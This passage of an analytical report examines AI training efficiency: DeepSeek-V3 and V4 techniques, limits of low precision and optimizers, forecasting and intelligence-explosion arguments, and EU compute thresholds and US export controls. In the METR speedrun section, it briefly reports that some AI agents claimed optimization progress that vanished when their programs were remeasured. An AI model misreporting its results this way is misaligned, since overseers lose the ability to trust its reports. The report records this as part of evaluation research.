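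DeepSeek tested both techniques at two model sizes. The table converts the change in loss on the Pile to a compute multiplier, again using an exponent of 0.05, and also lists the score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

| Technique | Total parameters | Loss before and after | Compute multiplier | HumanEval before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load balancing | 16 billion | 0.727 → 0.724 | 1.09× | 22.0 → 22.6 |
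| Load balancing | 229 billion | 0.656 → 0.652 | 1.13× | 40.2 → 46.3 |
| Multi-token prediction | 16 billion | 0.729 → 0.729 | 1.00× | 20.7 → 26.8 |
| Multi-token prediction | 229 billion | 0.658 → 0.657 | 1.03× | 44.5 → 53.7 |

The multipliers are rough, because rounding the losses to three decimals can by itself shift them by about 3 percent. In further tests of load balancing on models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, the loss fell by 0.005, which corresponds to a multiplier of about 1.05×.

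Multi-token prediction hardly changed the loss, but it raised most benchmark scores. The largest gains were in programming, where HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a single score has a standard error of 3 to 4 points. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the larger model did slightly worse with the technique. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points out that DeepSeek's comparison leaves out the extra training time. The technique adds one layer and a second pass through the output layer, which, from the published dimensions, amount to about 1.6 billion parameters, or 4 percent more operations. The improvement in loss therefore roughly offsets the added computation at best.

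**Compressed attention.** When a model writes text, it stores vectors for every earlier token. V3 compresses them to about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. This mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run. It also saves some memory during training, but its effect on V3's training cost is unknown because DeepSeek had adopted the method in its previous model and didn't test it again for V3.

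The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report says that FP8 "theoretically doubles" the speed of matrix multiplication, but gives no measured speedup. Two limits of the H800 chip reduce the gain. First, it keeps only about 14 bits when it adds up FP8 products, which caused errors of up to nearly 2 percent in DeepSeek's test with large random matrices. DeepSeek therefore moves the partial sums to 32-bit registers after every 128 products. Second, the chip can't apply a separate scale to each small block of values as it multiplies, so it spends more time moving data.

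In tests on roughly a trillion tokens, FP8's loss stayed within 0.25 percent of BF16's. Closing a full 0.25 percent gap would take 1.05× as much computation at a scaling exponent of 0.05, or about 1.2× under Besiroglu and colleagues' scaling law at Chinchilla's scale. If the speedup was between 1.15× and 1.4×, the net gain from FP8 could be anywhere from nothing to 1.4×. In an early variant with coarser scaling of the gradients, a 16-billion-parameter model failed after about 300 billion tokens, so a shorter test might have missed a flaw that would have ruined the main run.

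**Communication and pipeline engineering.** V3's router often sends a token to experts on other machines, and this communication takes about as long as the computation. DeepSeek's DualPipe software overlaps the two, which could at most double the speed compared with doing them in sequence. The gain over a competent rival would be smaller, because the rival would also have overlapped some of the work. DeepSeek also limited each token to experts on at most four machines, to reduce traffic over the slowest links.

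This engineering still adds overhead. DeepSeek reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, about 15 percent, for communication. Zhao and colleagues measured 19.9 seconds per training step, of which chips spent 2.1 seconds waiting for work from other parts of the model. The AdamW update took only 0.3 seconds. The headline cost leaves out some savings. The network design cost about $4,400 per connection instead of $7,500 for a conventional three-layer one, but the assumed rental price is $2 per chip-hour either way.

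**Optimizer and schedule.** DeepSeek kept the learning rate constant for the first 10 trillion tokens, lowered it along a cosine curve over the next 4.3 trillion and finished at two low constant rates. This schedule resembles warmup-stable-decay, but DeepSeek published no comparison with other schedules. Each step used 63 million tokens, about four times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Khona and colleagues found that AdamW becomes less token-efficient at batches about this large, so V3 may have needed more tokens than it would have with Muon. A 1.3× efficiency gain would have saved about $1.2 million of the pretraining cost.

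DeepSeek says only that V3's training text was "high-quality and diverse", with a larger share of mathematics and programming than its previous model had. This mix could explain why V3 beat Llama on math and code while having a slightly higher loss on the Pile, but nobody outside DeepSeek can test this by training another model on the same text.

### What public data can't separate

Zhao and colleagues explain that full-scale ablations would have cost too much. DeepSeek instead tested each technique on smaller models, did a little tuning at large scale, and then combined the techniques in a single run. The effect of each technique at full scale is therefore unknown, perhaps even to DeepSeek.

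Some of the techniques also depend on each other. DualPipe would have helped a dense model much less, because a dense model has no experts on other machines. If mixture of experts is counted first, DualPipe gets credit for up to 2×, but if DualPipe is counted first, most of that credit goes to mixture of experts. FP8 halves the data that chips send when they dispatch tokens to experts, so part of its benefit would show up as better communication. An outsider can estimate the total reduction in operations fairly well, but can't divide it between architecture and data, or divide utilization between FP8 and engineering.

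### A break with the trend or a point on it

In January 2025, many investors took V3's cost and the release of R1 as signs that powerful AI had suddenly become cheap, and U.S. technology stocks fell sharply. Amodei argued that V3 was an ordinary step. His calculation, quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions*, assumes that costs usually fall about 4× a year and that V3 is about 2× behind the best U.S. models on the scaling curve. A model 8× cheaper than U.S. models from a year earlier would therefore be "on trend".

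The costs he gives fit this only loosely. A comment on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a copy of his essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes him as saying that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Eight times V3's cost is $45 million. He also described V3 as close to U.S. models 7 to 10 months older, according to Gadget Review's *Anthropic CEO*. Using that gap instead of a full year, the same calculation gives a saving of 4.5× to 6.3×, which implies that the older model cost $25 million to $35 million. "A few tens of millions" covers all of these figures, so the comparison can't show whether V3 was on trend or somewhat ahead of it.

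Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for export controls on chips to China, so he had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement. But his conclusion holds up reasonably well, because he compares V3 with efficient closed models. The 9× multiplier over Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released five months before V3, looks like a clear break from the trend. Ho's best guess for Epoch AI, 10× a year, would give only 2.6× in five months, and even the upper end of his range, 50× a year, would give about 5×. But Meta had chosen a dense model when DeepSeek and others were already training mixture-of-experts models. Llama is therefore a weak baseline for measuring those five months of progress, much like a badly tuned AdamW in a comparison of optimizers.

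### What DeepSeek's V4 reports add

DeepSeek changed its optimizer in the next generation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models trained largely with Muon. V4-Pro, the larger, has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens. V4-Flash has 13 billion and trained on 32 trillion. By the 6ND formula, V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times as many as V3, and V4-Flash took 2.5 × 10²⁴, about a quarter fewer than V3.

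V4's introduction has no cost table like V3's. If V4's chips had done as many useful operations per hour as V3's, pretraining would have taken about 7.9 million chip-hours for Pro and 2.0 million for Flash. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $16 million and $4 million. These figures are illustrative, because better chips or software would lower the hours and a different rental price would change the cost.

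DeepSeek says that V4-Flash's base model beat that of V3.2, a later version of V3, on most benchmarks. V3.2 presumably needed at least as many operations as V3, so DeepSeek's methods improved by at least 1.3×. It is unclear how much of this came from Muon, because DeepSeek credits it with faster convergence and greater stability without giving a number, and V4 also changed the attention mechanism, the connections between layers and the amount of training text. NVIDIA's model card *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* lists the data collection and labeling methods as undisclosed.

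DeepSeek introduced FP4 for the experts' weights in V4 during post-training, to save memory and computation, so precision below FP8 didn't make pretraining cheaper. Current chips multiply FP4 by FP8 values no faster than they multiply two FP8 values, although DeepSeek estimates that future hardware could make the operation a third more efficient.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) moves further from AdamW. DeepSeek applies Muon separately to each attention head's query and key weights, which worked better than treating all heads as one matrix. For the embeddings and the output layer, it replaces Adam with a method that averages the gradients and then evens out the rows and columns of the update. This method stores one extra number per weight instead of Adam's two, and DeepSeek reports that it also outperforms Adam. These results suggest that V3 could have cost even less to train with better optimizers.

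## How much room is left, and what forecasts should assume

The gains from lower precision and higher utilization have calculable limits, and developers have already achieved much of what is possible. Optimizers and schedules have no known limit, but recent gains from them have mostly been small. Forecasters need to know which sources will keep producing gains and which can improve only once or twice more.

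### Ceilings on precision and utilization

If halving the number of bits doubles a chip's speed, going from 32 bits to 4 makes it at most 8× as fast. Going from 4 bits to 1, where a value can only be a plus or a minus, adds at most another 4×. A developer who already trains in FP8 has used 4× of the first 8×. Some chips can exceed this rule, and NVIDIA's GB300 is 1.5× as fast in FP4 as the rule would give.

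A whole training run gains less. In the earlier example, matrix multiplication takes 70 percent of a BF16 step. Moving from FP8 to FP4 then makes the step 1.37× as fast, and moving from FP4 to 1 bit makes it another 1.38× as fast. Even if the chip multiplied matrices instantly, the step would be only 1.6× as fast as in FP4. These figures ignore any loss of accuracy.

Utilization can't pass 100 percent, so a run at 40 percent can gain at most 2.5×. Reaching 55 percent, the highest figure reported for a large cluster, would be a gain of 1.4×. At Epoch AI's tentative growth rate of 1.1× a year, that would take a little over three years.

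Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) gives a more hopeful estimate from Dan Fu, who leads the cloud company's work on kernels, the low-level programs that run on the chips. He puts utilization at about 20 percent in runs like those of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, and argues that better software and FP4 training could yield another order of magnitude. His 20 percent matches those models' utilization against the FP8 peak, so the fivefold gain from raising utilization to 100 percent already includes the full doubling of speed from FP8.

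It is safer to calculate one ceiling for both sources. The H100 run in the earlier accounting example sustained 498 teraFLOP per second in FP8, a quarter of the chip's peak. If the chip could run FP4 at twice its FP8 speed and never had to wait for data, it would be about 8× as fast. No real run will reach that limit, and even an 8× gain would equal only 23 months of progress if forecasters assume that efficiency improves 3× a year.

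### Is low precision nearly exhausted?

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks that little room is left. According to The Decoder, he called Kumar and colleagues' paper on scaling laws for precision "the most important paper in a long time" and said it showed that the field had reached the limits of quantization. Under its scaling law, the best precision is 7 to 8 bits. Citing this and the physical limits of chips, Dettmers predicted a "perfect storm" for the end of scaling. In *The End of GPU Scaling?*, a FirstMark podcast discussion with Fu, he argued that computation is physical and limited by moving data through memory, and that GPUs won't improve meaningfully. Fu replied that existing chips still have a lot of unused capacity.

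Kumar and colleagues' law is weaker evidence about 4-bit precision than about 8-bit, because they mostly tested integer formats on fairly small models. In 2025, *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* reported what NVIDIA believes is the first successful 4-bit training of billion-parameter models on several trillion tokens. NVIDIA designed both the format and the chips for 4-bit training.

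Training recipes for FP4 also improved in 2026. Agrusa and colleagues made four changes to NVIDIA's recipe, each of which lowered the loss. The most useful one replaced stochastic rounding of the gradients with a method that rotates the values at random, rounds them, and rescales each block, which keeps the result correct on average with less error. On the 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, the loss gap to BF16 fell by 0.36 percentage points, to 0.81 percent. If total loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, the extra compute needed to match BF16 fell from about 26 percent to 17 percent.

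Better rounding may not close the rest of the gap. When Agrusa and colleagues trained with every layer in 4 bits, the gap kept growing whichever recipe they used. They suspect that some layers need numbers the format can't represent and so have to stay in BF16.

Dettmers was probably wrong to treat 8 bits as the limit, but close to right about how much gain is left. In the tests of NVFP4 described earlier, the net multiplier over BF16 was between 1.1× and 1.4×, about the same as the raw speedups from FP8. Nobody has shown that complete pretraining below 4 bits gives a net gain at large scale, so a forecast shouldn't assume one.

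### Ceilings on optimizers and schedules

Training must take some minimum number of operations, because a model has to see enough text to learn from it, but nobody knows what that minimum is. Optimization theory gives lower bounds on the number of steps. On smooth, bowl-shaped functions, for example, no method that uses only gradients can guarantee an error that falls faster than 1/T² after T steps. But that bound is for the hardest such function, and a language model's loss is not bowl-shaped. The bound also doesn't cover methods that use second derivatives, which measure how the gradient changes as the weights move.

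Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) looked for a limit experimentally in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*. Newton's method chooses each step using the second derivatives for every pair of weights, which for a model with 150 million weights would fill a table of more than 10¹⁶ numbers. They used the simpler Gauss-Newton method, which keeps the curvature of the loss function but ignores the curvature of the model. To avoid storing the table, at each step they replaced the model with a linear approximation and the loss with a quadratic one, ran Muon on this easier problem for many small steps, and then searched for the best distance to move in the resulting direction.

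Researchers trained models of 45 million and 150 million parameters with batches so large that making them larger no longer saved steps. To reach a loss of 3.25, SOAP needed 292 steps and the Gauss-Newton method needed 54, or 5.4× fewer. A version of Gauss-Newton that ignored interactions between layers needed 78. A better optimizer might therefore get much of the benefit while still treating each layer separately, as current optimizers do.

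The 5.4× reflects how much time a developer with a very large cluster might save, not a 5.4× cut in operations, because each Gauss-Newton step contains many small Muon steps. Abreu and colleagues point out that their method can't outperform Muon training the real model directly on the same small batches. They also think a more exact calculation of each step might do better still, so the 54 steps aren't a proven minimum.

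Optimizers were still improving in 2026, though the gains were getting smaller on one public benchmark, a version of the NanoGPT speedrun that counts the steps needed to reach a target loss. Moving from AdamW to Muon cut the steps by a factor of 1.7, but the fastest entry that Wen and colleagues list, a variant of SOAP combined with their Hyperball method, cut them by only a further factor of 1.06. The 1.7 is probably too high, because the AdamW result comes from a single run and the Muon result from a tuned one. Hyperball's larger gain at 1.2 billion parameters suggests that better optimizers could save more steps on larger models, though the baseline for that result is in doubt.

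METR found no slowdown in the main speedrun, where contestants may change the architecture as well as the optimizer. Since January 2025, the average speedup per record has held steady, and so has the labor required, at very roughly 16 hours for each 1 percent speedup. At that rate, doubling the speed would take about 1,100 hours, or around $170,000 in wages. METR finds this stability somewhat surprising because the easiest improvements should come first. The labor estimate is based on interviews with two contributors and AI-generated guesses about the rest. Testing an idea also costs almost nothing on a model that trains in under two minutes, whereas developers of large models have to pay for tests at scale.

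Learning-rate schedules have been even less promising. The common ones differ by less than 5 percent, so a forecast can reasonably leave them out.

### What a single gain does to a forecast

A one-off gain makes every later level of effective compute arrive earlier by the same amount of time, without making the trend steeper. If efficiency improves by a factor of g a year and a new method adds a gain of m, the shift is

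**shift in years = ln m / ln g**

For a 2× gain on a trend of 3× a year, the shift is 0.693/1.099 = 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months. The table gives the shift in months for other gains and for the slowest and fastest trends that seem plausible from the earlier estimates.

| One-off gain | Trend of 1.6× a year | Trend of 3× a year | Trend of 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
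| 1.3× | 6.7 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 2× | 17.7 | 7.6 | 3.6 |
| 8× | 53 | 23 | 11 |

The shift is smaller still if the forecast includes growth in physical computation. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training computation of notable models grows 4.1× a year. With efficiency growing 3× a year, effective compute grows 12.3× a year, and a 2× gain equals only 3.3 months of growth.

Forecasts often shouldn't add a one-off gain to the trend. A trend of 3× a year already includes many such gains, some of them from new optimizers, so extending it and then multiplying by 1.3 for Muon counts part of the same progress twice. Adding a gain makes sense only if it is larger than what usually arrives in that time, or if the trend leaves out its source, as the 3× figure leaves out the speed gained from lower precision.

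The slope of the trend changes when a source of growth speeds up or runs out. Peak speed per chip in the largest training runs has grown 1.4× a year, partly because of new formats, while Epoch AI estimates about 1.2× a year for chips in general without tensor cores and low-precision formats. If growth fell from the first rate to the second, chips would be 2.5× as fast after five years instead of 5.4×. If new optimizers have been adding 1.3× every two years and then stop, efficiency after five years would be 1.9× lower than the trend implies, a delay of about seven months at a growth rate of 3× a year.

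### How the baseline changes the trend

Gundlach and colleagues' series of mixture-of-experts Transformers improves 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM and 0 percent a year when measured against a dense Transformer.

The difference comes from the exponents in the formula for f(C), which are 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. The gap therefore widens as training runs get larger. Even without new inventions, computation growing 4.1× a year makes the multiplier grow by roughly 50 to 70 percent a year, depending on whether the growth applies to the LSTM's operations or the Transformer's. Gundlach and colleagues assume that dense and mixture-of-experts Transformers have the same exponent, so the multiplier between them stays at 2× at any scale.

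Both rates are correct, but a forecaster has to use each with the scaling law of its own baseline. Suppose computation grows 4.1× a year for five years, or about 1,160× in total, and methods don't change. On the Transformer's own curve, the reducible loss falls to 1,160^(−0.093), or 52 percent of its starting value. If the forecaster first multiplies the computation by 11.5, for five years of 63 percent growth, the same curve gives 41 percent. That figure is too low, because the 11.5× measures how much further the LSTM has fallen behind, and the Transformer's curve already describes how Transformers improve with scale.

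The 0 percent figure may be too low. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with scale. The advantage is 7× at 10²² operations in one and 20× at 10²⁰ in the other. The estimates differ in size, but if either study is right that the advantage grows, the multiplier against dense Transformers is also rising.

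This is another reason to measure gains against developers' current recipe, since gains measured against a 2012 model combine the benefit of new ideas with the growing benefit of old ones.

### Whether automated research could speed up progress without more compute

Some researchers expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve training methods, which produces more or better AI systems to do the research on the same chips. Whether progress then accelerates depends on r, the return to research effort. Each doubling of the total research done so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r, and progress accelerates when r is above 1.

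In a simple model, the amount of AI research done each month rises in proportion to efficiency, and each doubling of total research takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. With r = 1.4 this factor is 0.76, so if the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take about 9 and 7 months. With r = 0.7 the factor is 1.23, and they take about 15 and 18 months.

In his article for Epoch AI, Ho says that published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Many of them assume that efficiency improves 3× a year, but Ho's own guess is 10×. Because r is proportional to the logarithm of the yearly gain, using his guess would roughly double those estimates and make an explosion more likely.

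If past efficiency improved largely because training runs grew, however, research alone achieved less than the estimates of r assume. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as computation grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months with computation held at 10¹⁸ operations. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the switch to the Transformer.

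Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that if progress were half as fast with training computation held constant, r would also halve, which "could very plausibly block" an explosion. In the simple model, r would fall from 1.4 to 0.7. The article argues that a shortage of good training data would be less of an obstacle. Once AI systems surpass human experts, they would have to create better data themselves, which might make every step take 50 percent longer, but each step would still be shorter than the one before because r would not change.

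People who think an explosion is still possible have several replies.

- Different improvements may become available at different scales. Forethought suggests that a research effort with fixed but very large computing power, such as training runs of 10³² operations, might find many methods that don't work at today's scale. In that case the slow progress at 10¹⁸ operations would be a poor guide.
- Better data could raise capability without larger training runs. Ho thinks it explains recent progress better than scale-dependent methods do, since models improved over the past year without much growth in training computation. However, Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training text helped small runs but became harmful with enough computation, so gains from data may depend on scale too.
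- Automated researchers might find many constant-factor gains, which don't need larger training runs to pay off.

Optimizers are the best candidates for the last of these, because the gain from SGD to AdamW seems to be the same at every scale. But the known gains are small. To sustain an explosion, AI researchers would need to keep finding 1.3× improvements that stack. Lower precision and higher utilization would help at first, since they also let the same chips run more AI researchers, but their combined ceiling of about 8× allows only three doublings.

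Finding improvements also takes computing power, because results from short or small runs may not hold in longer or larger ones, as with FP4 recipes and Muon. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". An automated researcher with a fixed number of chips would have to choose between testing a few ideas at large scale and testing many at smaller scales, where the results may mislead.

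METR had AI agents work on their own to speed up the March 2026 record of the NanoGPT speedrun, in six long runs, most of which cost more than $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 reported progress that disappeared when METR remeasured their final programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements, though METR judged only about 70 percent of the changes good enough for the contest's maintainer to accept. METR estimated that human researchers could have done equally well with a budget of $0 to $3,000. At METR's estimate of $2,500 per 1 percent, the best agents were ahead of people only for roughly the first 1 percent. Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, although METR says its setup probably used computing power inefficiently. METR didn't test people working with agents, who could do better than either alone, and newer models may do better on their own.

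Ho now thinks an explosion is less likely than he used to, but he concludes that the need for computation doesn't rule it out. He still gives about a 15 percent chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year.

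## Compute thresholds and export controls when precision and efficiency change

Governments regulate computation for AI in two main ways. The EU AI Act and some US state laws set a threshold for the number of operations used to train a model, and an operation counts the same at any precision. US export controls limit the speed of chips and weight that speed by the number of bits per operation. Better optimizers, lower precision and higher utilization affect these measures differently, and some of the gains don't show up in either.

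### How the laws count training operations

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, EU regulators presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Its developer then has stricter duties to manage risk than the transparency duties that apply to every general-purpose model.

The Act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The rest of the definition describes how computers store such numbers but doesn't weight operations by the numbers' length, so one FP4 multiplication counts as much as one in FP32. Taken literally, the definition also leaves out integer arithmetic. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, includes it by setting a threshold of 10²⁶ "integer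 or floating-point operations", counting those for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's RAISE Act uses the same number.

The European Commission (2025) published guidelines on how to estimate total training compute. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, developers must include all computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training text. They can estimate it from the hardware, which corresponds to the accounting identity, or from the model's architecture, which corresponds to the 6ND formula. Erben and colleagues analyzed both methods for the Commission.

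The hardware method gives the right answer only if the peak speed and the utilization refer to the same number format. Suppose a developer trains a model for 5 million hours on H100 chips, and a regulator assumes 40 percent utilization. The total is 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP using the chip's FP16 peak and 1.4 × 10²⁵ using its FP8 peak, so the choice of peak decides whether the model crosses the threshold. If the run used FP8 and was 1.26× as fast as it would have been in FP16, as with Apertus, the true figure is about 9 × 10²⁴.

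Counting conventions can matter just as much. The 6ND formula puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining at 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 3 percent below the EU threshold. But the formula omits part of attention's compute, which added 13 percent for V3, and the total must also include fine-tuning. V4-Pro is therefore probably over the threshold.

A company that modifies someone else's model can also become responsible for it. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that this usually depends on whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure and the original is a systemic-risk model, the limit is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A more efficient fine-tuning method lets a company change a model further before reaching either limit.

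### How the export rules rate a chip

US export controls use a measure called total processing performance (TPP). The formula is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation**

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which datasheets count as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the advertised speed in teraFLOP per second. For the H100, multiplying that speed by the bit length gives 989 × 16 = 15,824 in FP16 and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 in FP8. If a chip's formats give different values, the highest one counts.

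According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the older export-control formula gave inflated ratings to computers that worked on short numbers, and officials replaced it with one based on 64-bit speed. But 64-bit speed would be a poor measure of AI chips, which do most of their training work in 16 bits or fewer. Total processing performance (TPP) includes the shorter formats but weights operations in proportion to their bit length.

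The limits also use performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimeters. This makes it harder to avoid the controls by combining many small, advanced chips. The table gives the limits for chips designed or marketed for data centers.

| Export category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
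| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The A100 has a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the top limit, and the H100's TPP is more than three times the limit.

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licenses worldwide for the most powerful chips. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that exporters already needed a license for about 40 countries, and for companies headquartered in China and certain other countries, wherever those companies operate. The new rule extends the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US companies that meet reporting requirements.

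The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2025 rule had also controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The November rule removes this control, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. The alert doesn't list the TPP limits among the changes, so they appear to still be in force in December 2026.

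The same seems true of the rules for selling chips to China, which the agency relaxed in January 2026. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), officials review applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. They normally refuse applications for chips above either limit. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X are among the chips that qualify. The rule covers only direct exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. The exporter must show that US customers have enough supply, and the combined TPP of a product it ships to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to US customers. An independent US laboratory must check the chip's specifications before shipment.

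The November rule extends controls to rented computing power. An exporter needs a license if it knows that a data center anywhere will give companies based in China, Macau or other restricted countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and dividing by the H100's TPP gives 758. Morrison Foerster notes that the limit applies across data centers that work together as a single system, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting chips between sites. The agency exempted the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

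### What each measure misses

The table shows how four changes would affect a developer who wants to train a model of fixed quality.

| Change | Operations counted | TPP of the cluster | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer with a 1.3× compute multiplier | 23% fewer | same | 23% shorter |
| FP8 instead of BF16, 1.26× speedup | about the same | same | 21% shorter |
| Utilization raised from 40% to 50% | same | same | 20% shorter |
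| Twice as many chips, same utilization | same | doubled | 50% shorter |

A threshold on operations can even discourage lower precision. On the mixture-of-experts model that Agrusa and colleagues tested, FP4 training needed about 17 percent more computation to match BF16. A developer who trained a model in BF16 with 9 × 10²⁴ operations would stay under the EU threshold. Training an equally good model in FP4 would take about 1.05 × 10²⁵ operations and cross it, although the FP4 run would probably finish sooner.

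TPP treats two FP8 operations as equal to one FP16 operation, so a chip that runs FP8 at twice its FP16 speed gets no higher rating than a chip with the same FP16 speed that can't use FP8 at all. The export limits therefore don't count the speedups of 1.15× to 1.4× in the larger FP8 runs, or indirect benefits of short formats such as fitting a larger batch into memory or moving less data between chips. FP4, however, can raise a chip's TPP. NVIDIA's GB300 runs FP4 six times as fast as BF16, so its TPP is 6 × 4/16 = 1.5 times as high as its BF16 speed alone would give, even for a customer who trains only in BF16.

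Memory speed is the clearest example of what total processing performance (TPP) misses. Nvidia designed the H20 for sale in China with a TPP just under 2,400, but gave it faster memory than the H100, which made it well suited to running trained models. In April 2025 the US government required an export license for the H20 anyway, and for other chips with similar memory or interconnect bandwidth. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, but its memory is about 40 percent faster. The January 2026 rule partly addresses this problem by limiting memory bandwidth. It also requires exporters to report a chip's interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and power consumption, but sets no limits on these for a chip to qualify for case-by-case review.

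Neither TPP nor its total across a data center depends on how long the chips run. At 40 percent utilization in FP16, 758 H100s can do 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, just under the EU threshold. A 1.26× speedup from FP8 raises that to 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above it. Training DeepSeek-V3 on that many chips would take about five months. A customer can therefore stay within the access limit and still train a strong model if it is willing to wait.

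### How a fixed threshold drifts

When training methods improve, the same threshold corresponds to a more capable model each year. If efficiency improves by a factor of g a year, a capability that needed 10²⁵ operations at the start needs

**C(t) = 10²⁵ / gᵗ**

after t years. At 3× a year, that is 3.3 × 10²⁴ after one year. The table uses the same three rates as the forecasts above.

| Years later | 1.6× a year | 3× a year | 10× a year |
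|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²³ | 1.0 × 10²² |

If optimizers added 1.3× over two years and nothing else improved, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations at the start would still need 7.7 × 10²⁴ at the end, so a regulator can't estimate the fall in required operations by following optimizers alone. Lower precision doesn't contribute to that fall.

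Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, in response to developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". A recital to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, makes the same point. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state's definitions.

Neither the article nor the recital makes clear which way the threshold should move. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it if the aim is to cover every model above a certain level of capability, while growing training budgets are a reason to raise it if the aim is to cover only the most advanced models. More efficient hardware is also a reason to raise it, because it lets more developers afford 10²⁵ operations without making each operation more useful.

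If the threshold had tracked a fixed capability, falling 3× a year since the Act came into force in August 2024, it would be 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP by December 2026. If it had tracked the computation used to train notable models, rising 4.1× a year, it would be 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 350 times higher. Which aim is right depends on the risk. Help with making a weapon is as dangerous from a model trained with little compute as from one trained with a lot, which favors tracking a fixed capability. A risk that nobody has seen before is more likely to appear first in the most capable models, which favors a threshold that rises with them.

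### Are compute thresholds still useful?

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute thresholds as a first filter. They argue that computation correlates with capability and risk, and that outsiders can check it. A developer also knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, when there is no model to test. In their view, crossing the threshold should lead to notification and further tests, and the test results should inform which safety measures the developer takes. They don't claim that computation measures risk well enough to decide those measures.

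Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls current thresholds shortsighted and expects they will not reduce risk. She argues that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, and that researchers are poor at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. Smaller models often outperform larger ones, and techniques applied after training can improve a model's abilities with little extra computation. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) makes a similar case against the EU threshold, citing efficiency gains, distillation and reinforcement learning.

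Distillation is a particular problem for compute thresholds. The Commission's guidelines count the operations used to generate synthetic text, but most of the computation behind that text went into training the stronger model that generated it.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since Heim and Koessler also want regulators to update thresholds and add other measures. The main question is how many dangerous models a compute threshold would miss. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is well over the EU threshold, while DeepSeek-V3, which matched or beat it on most tests, is well under. A threshold that misses one of those two models needs a reliable backup, and the Act provides one by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The threshold identifies most of the largest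 models with little effort, so it is worth keeping as long as the Commission uses that power.

### Proposed repairs

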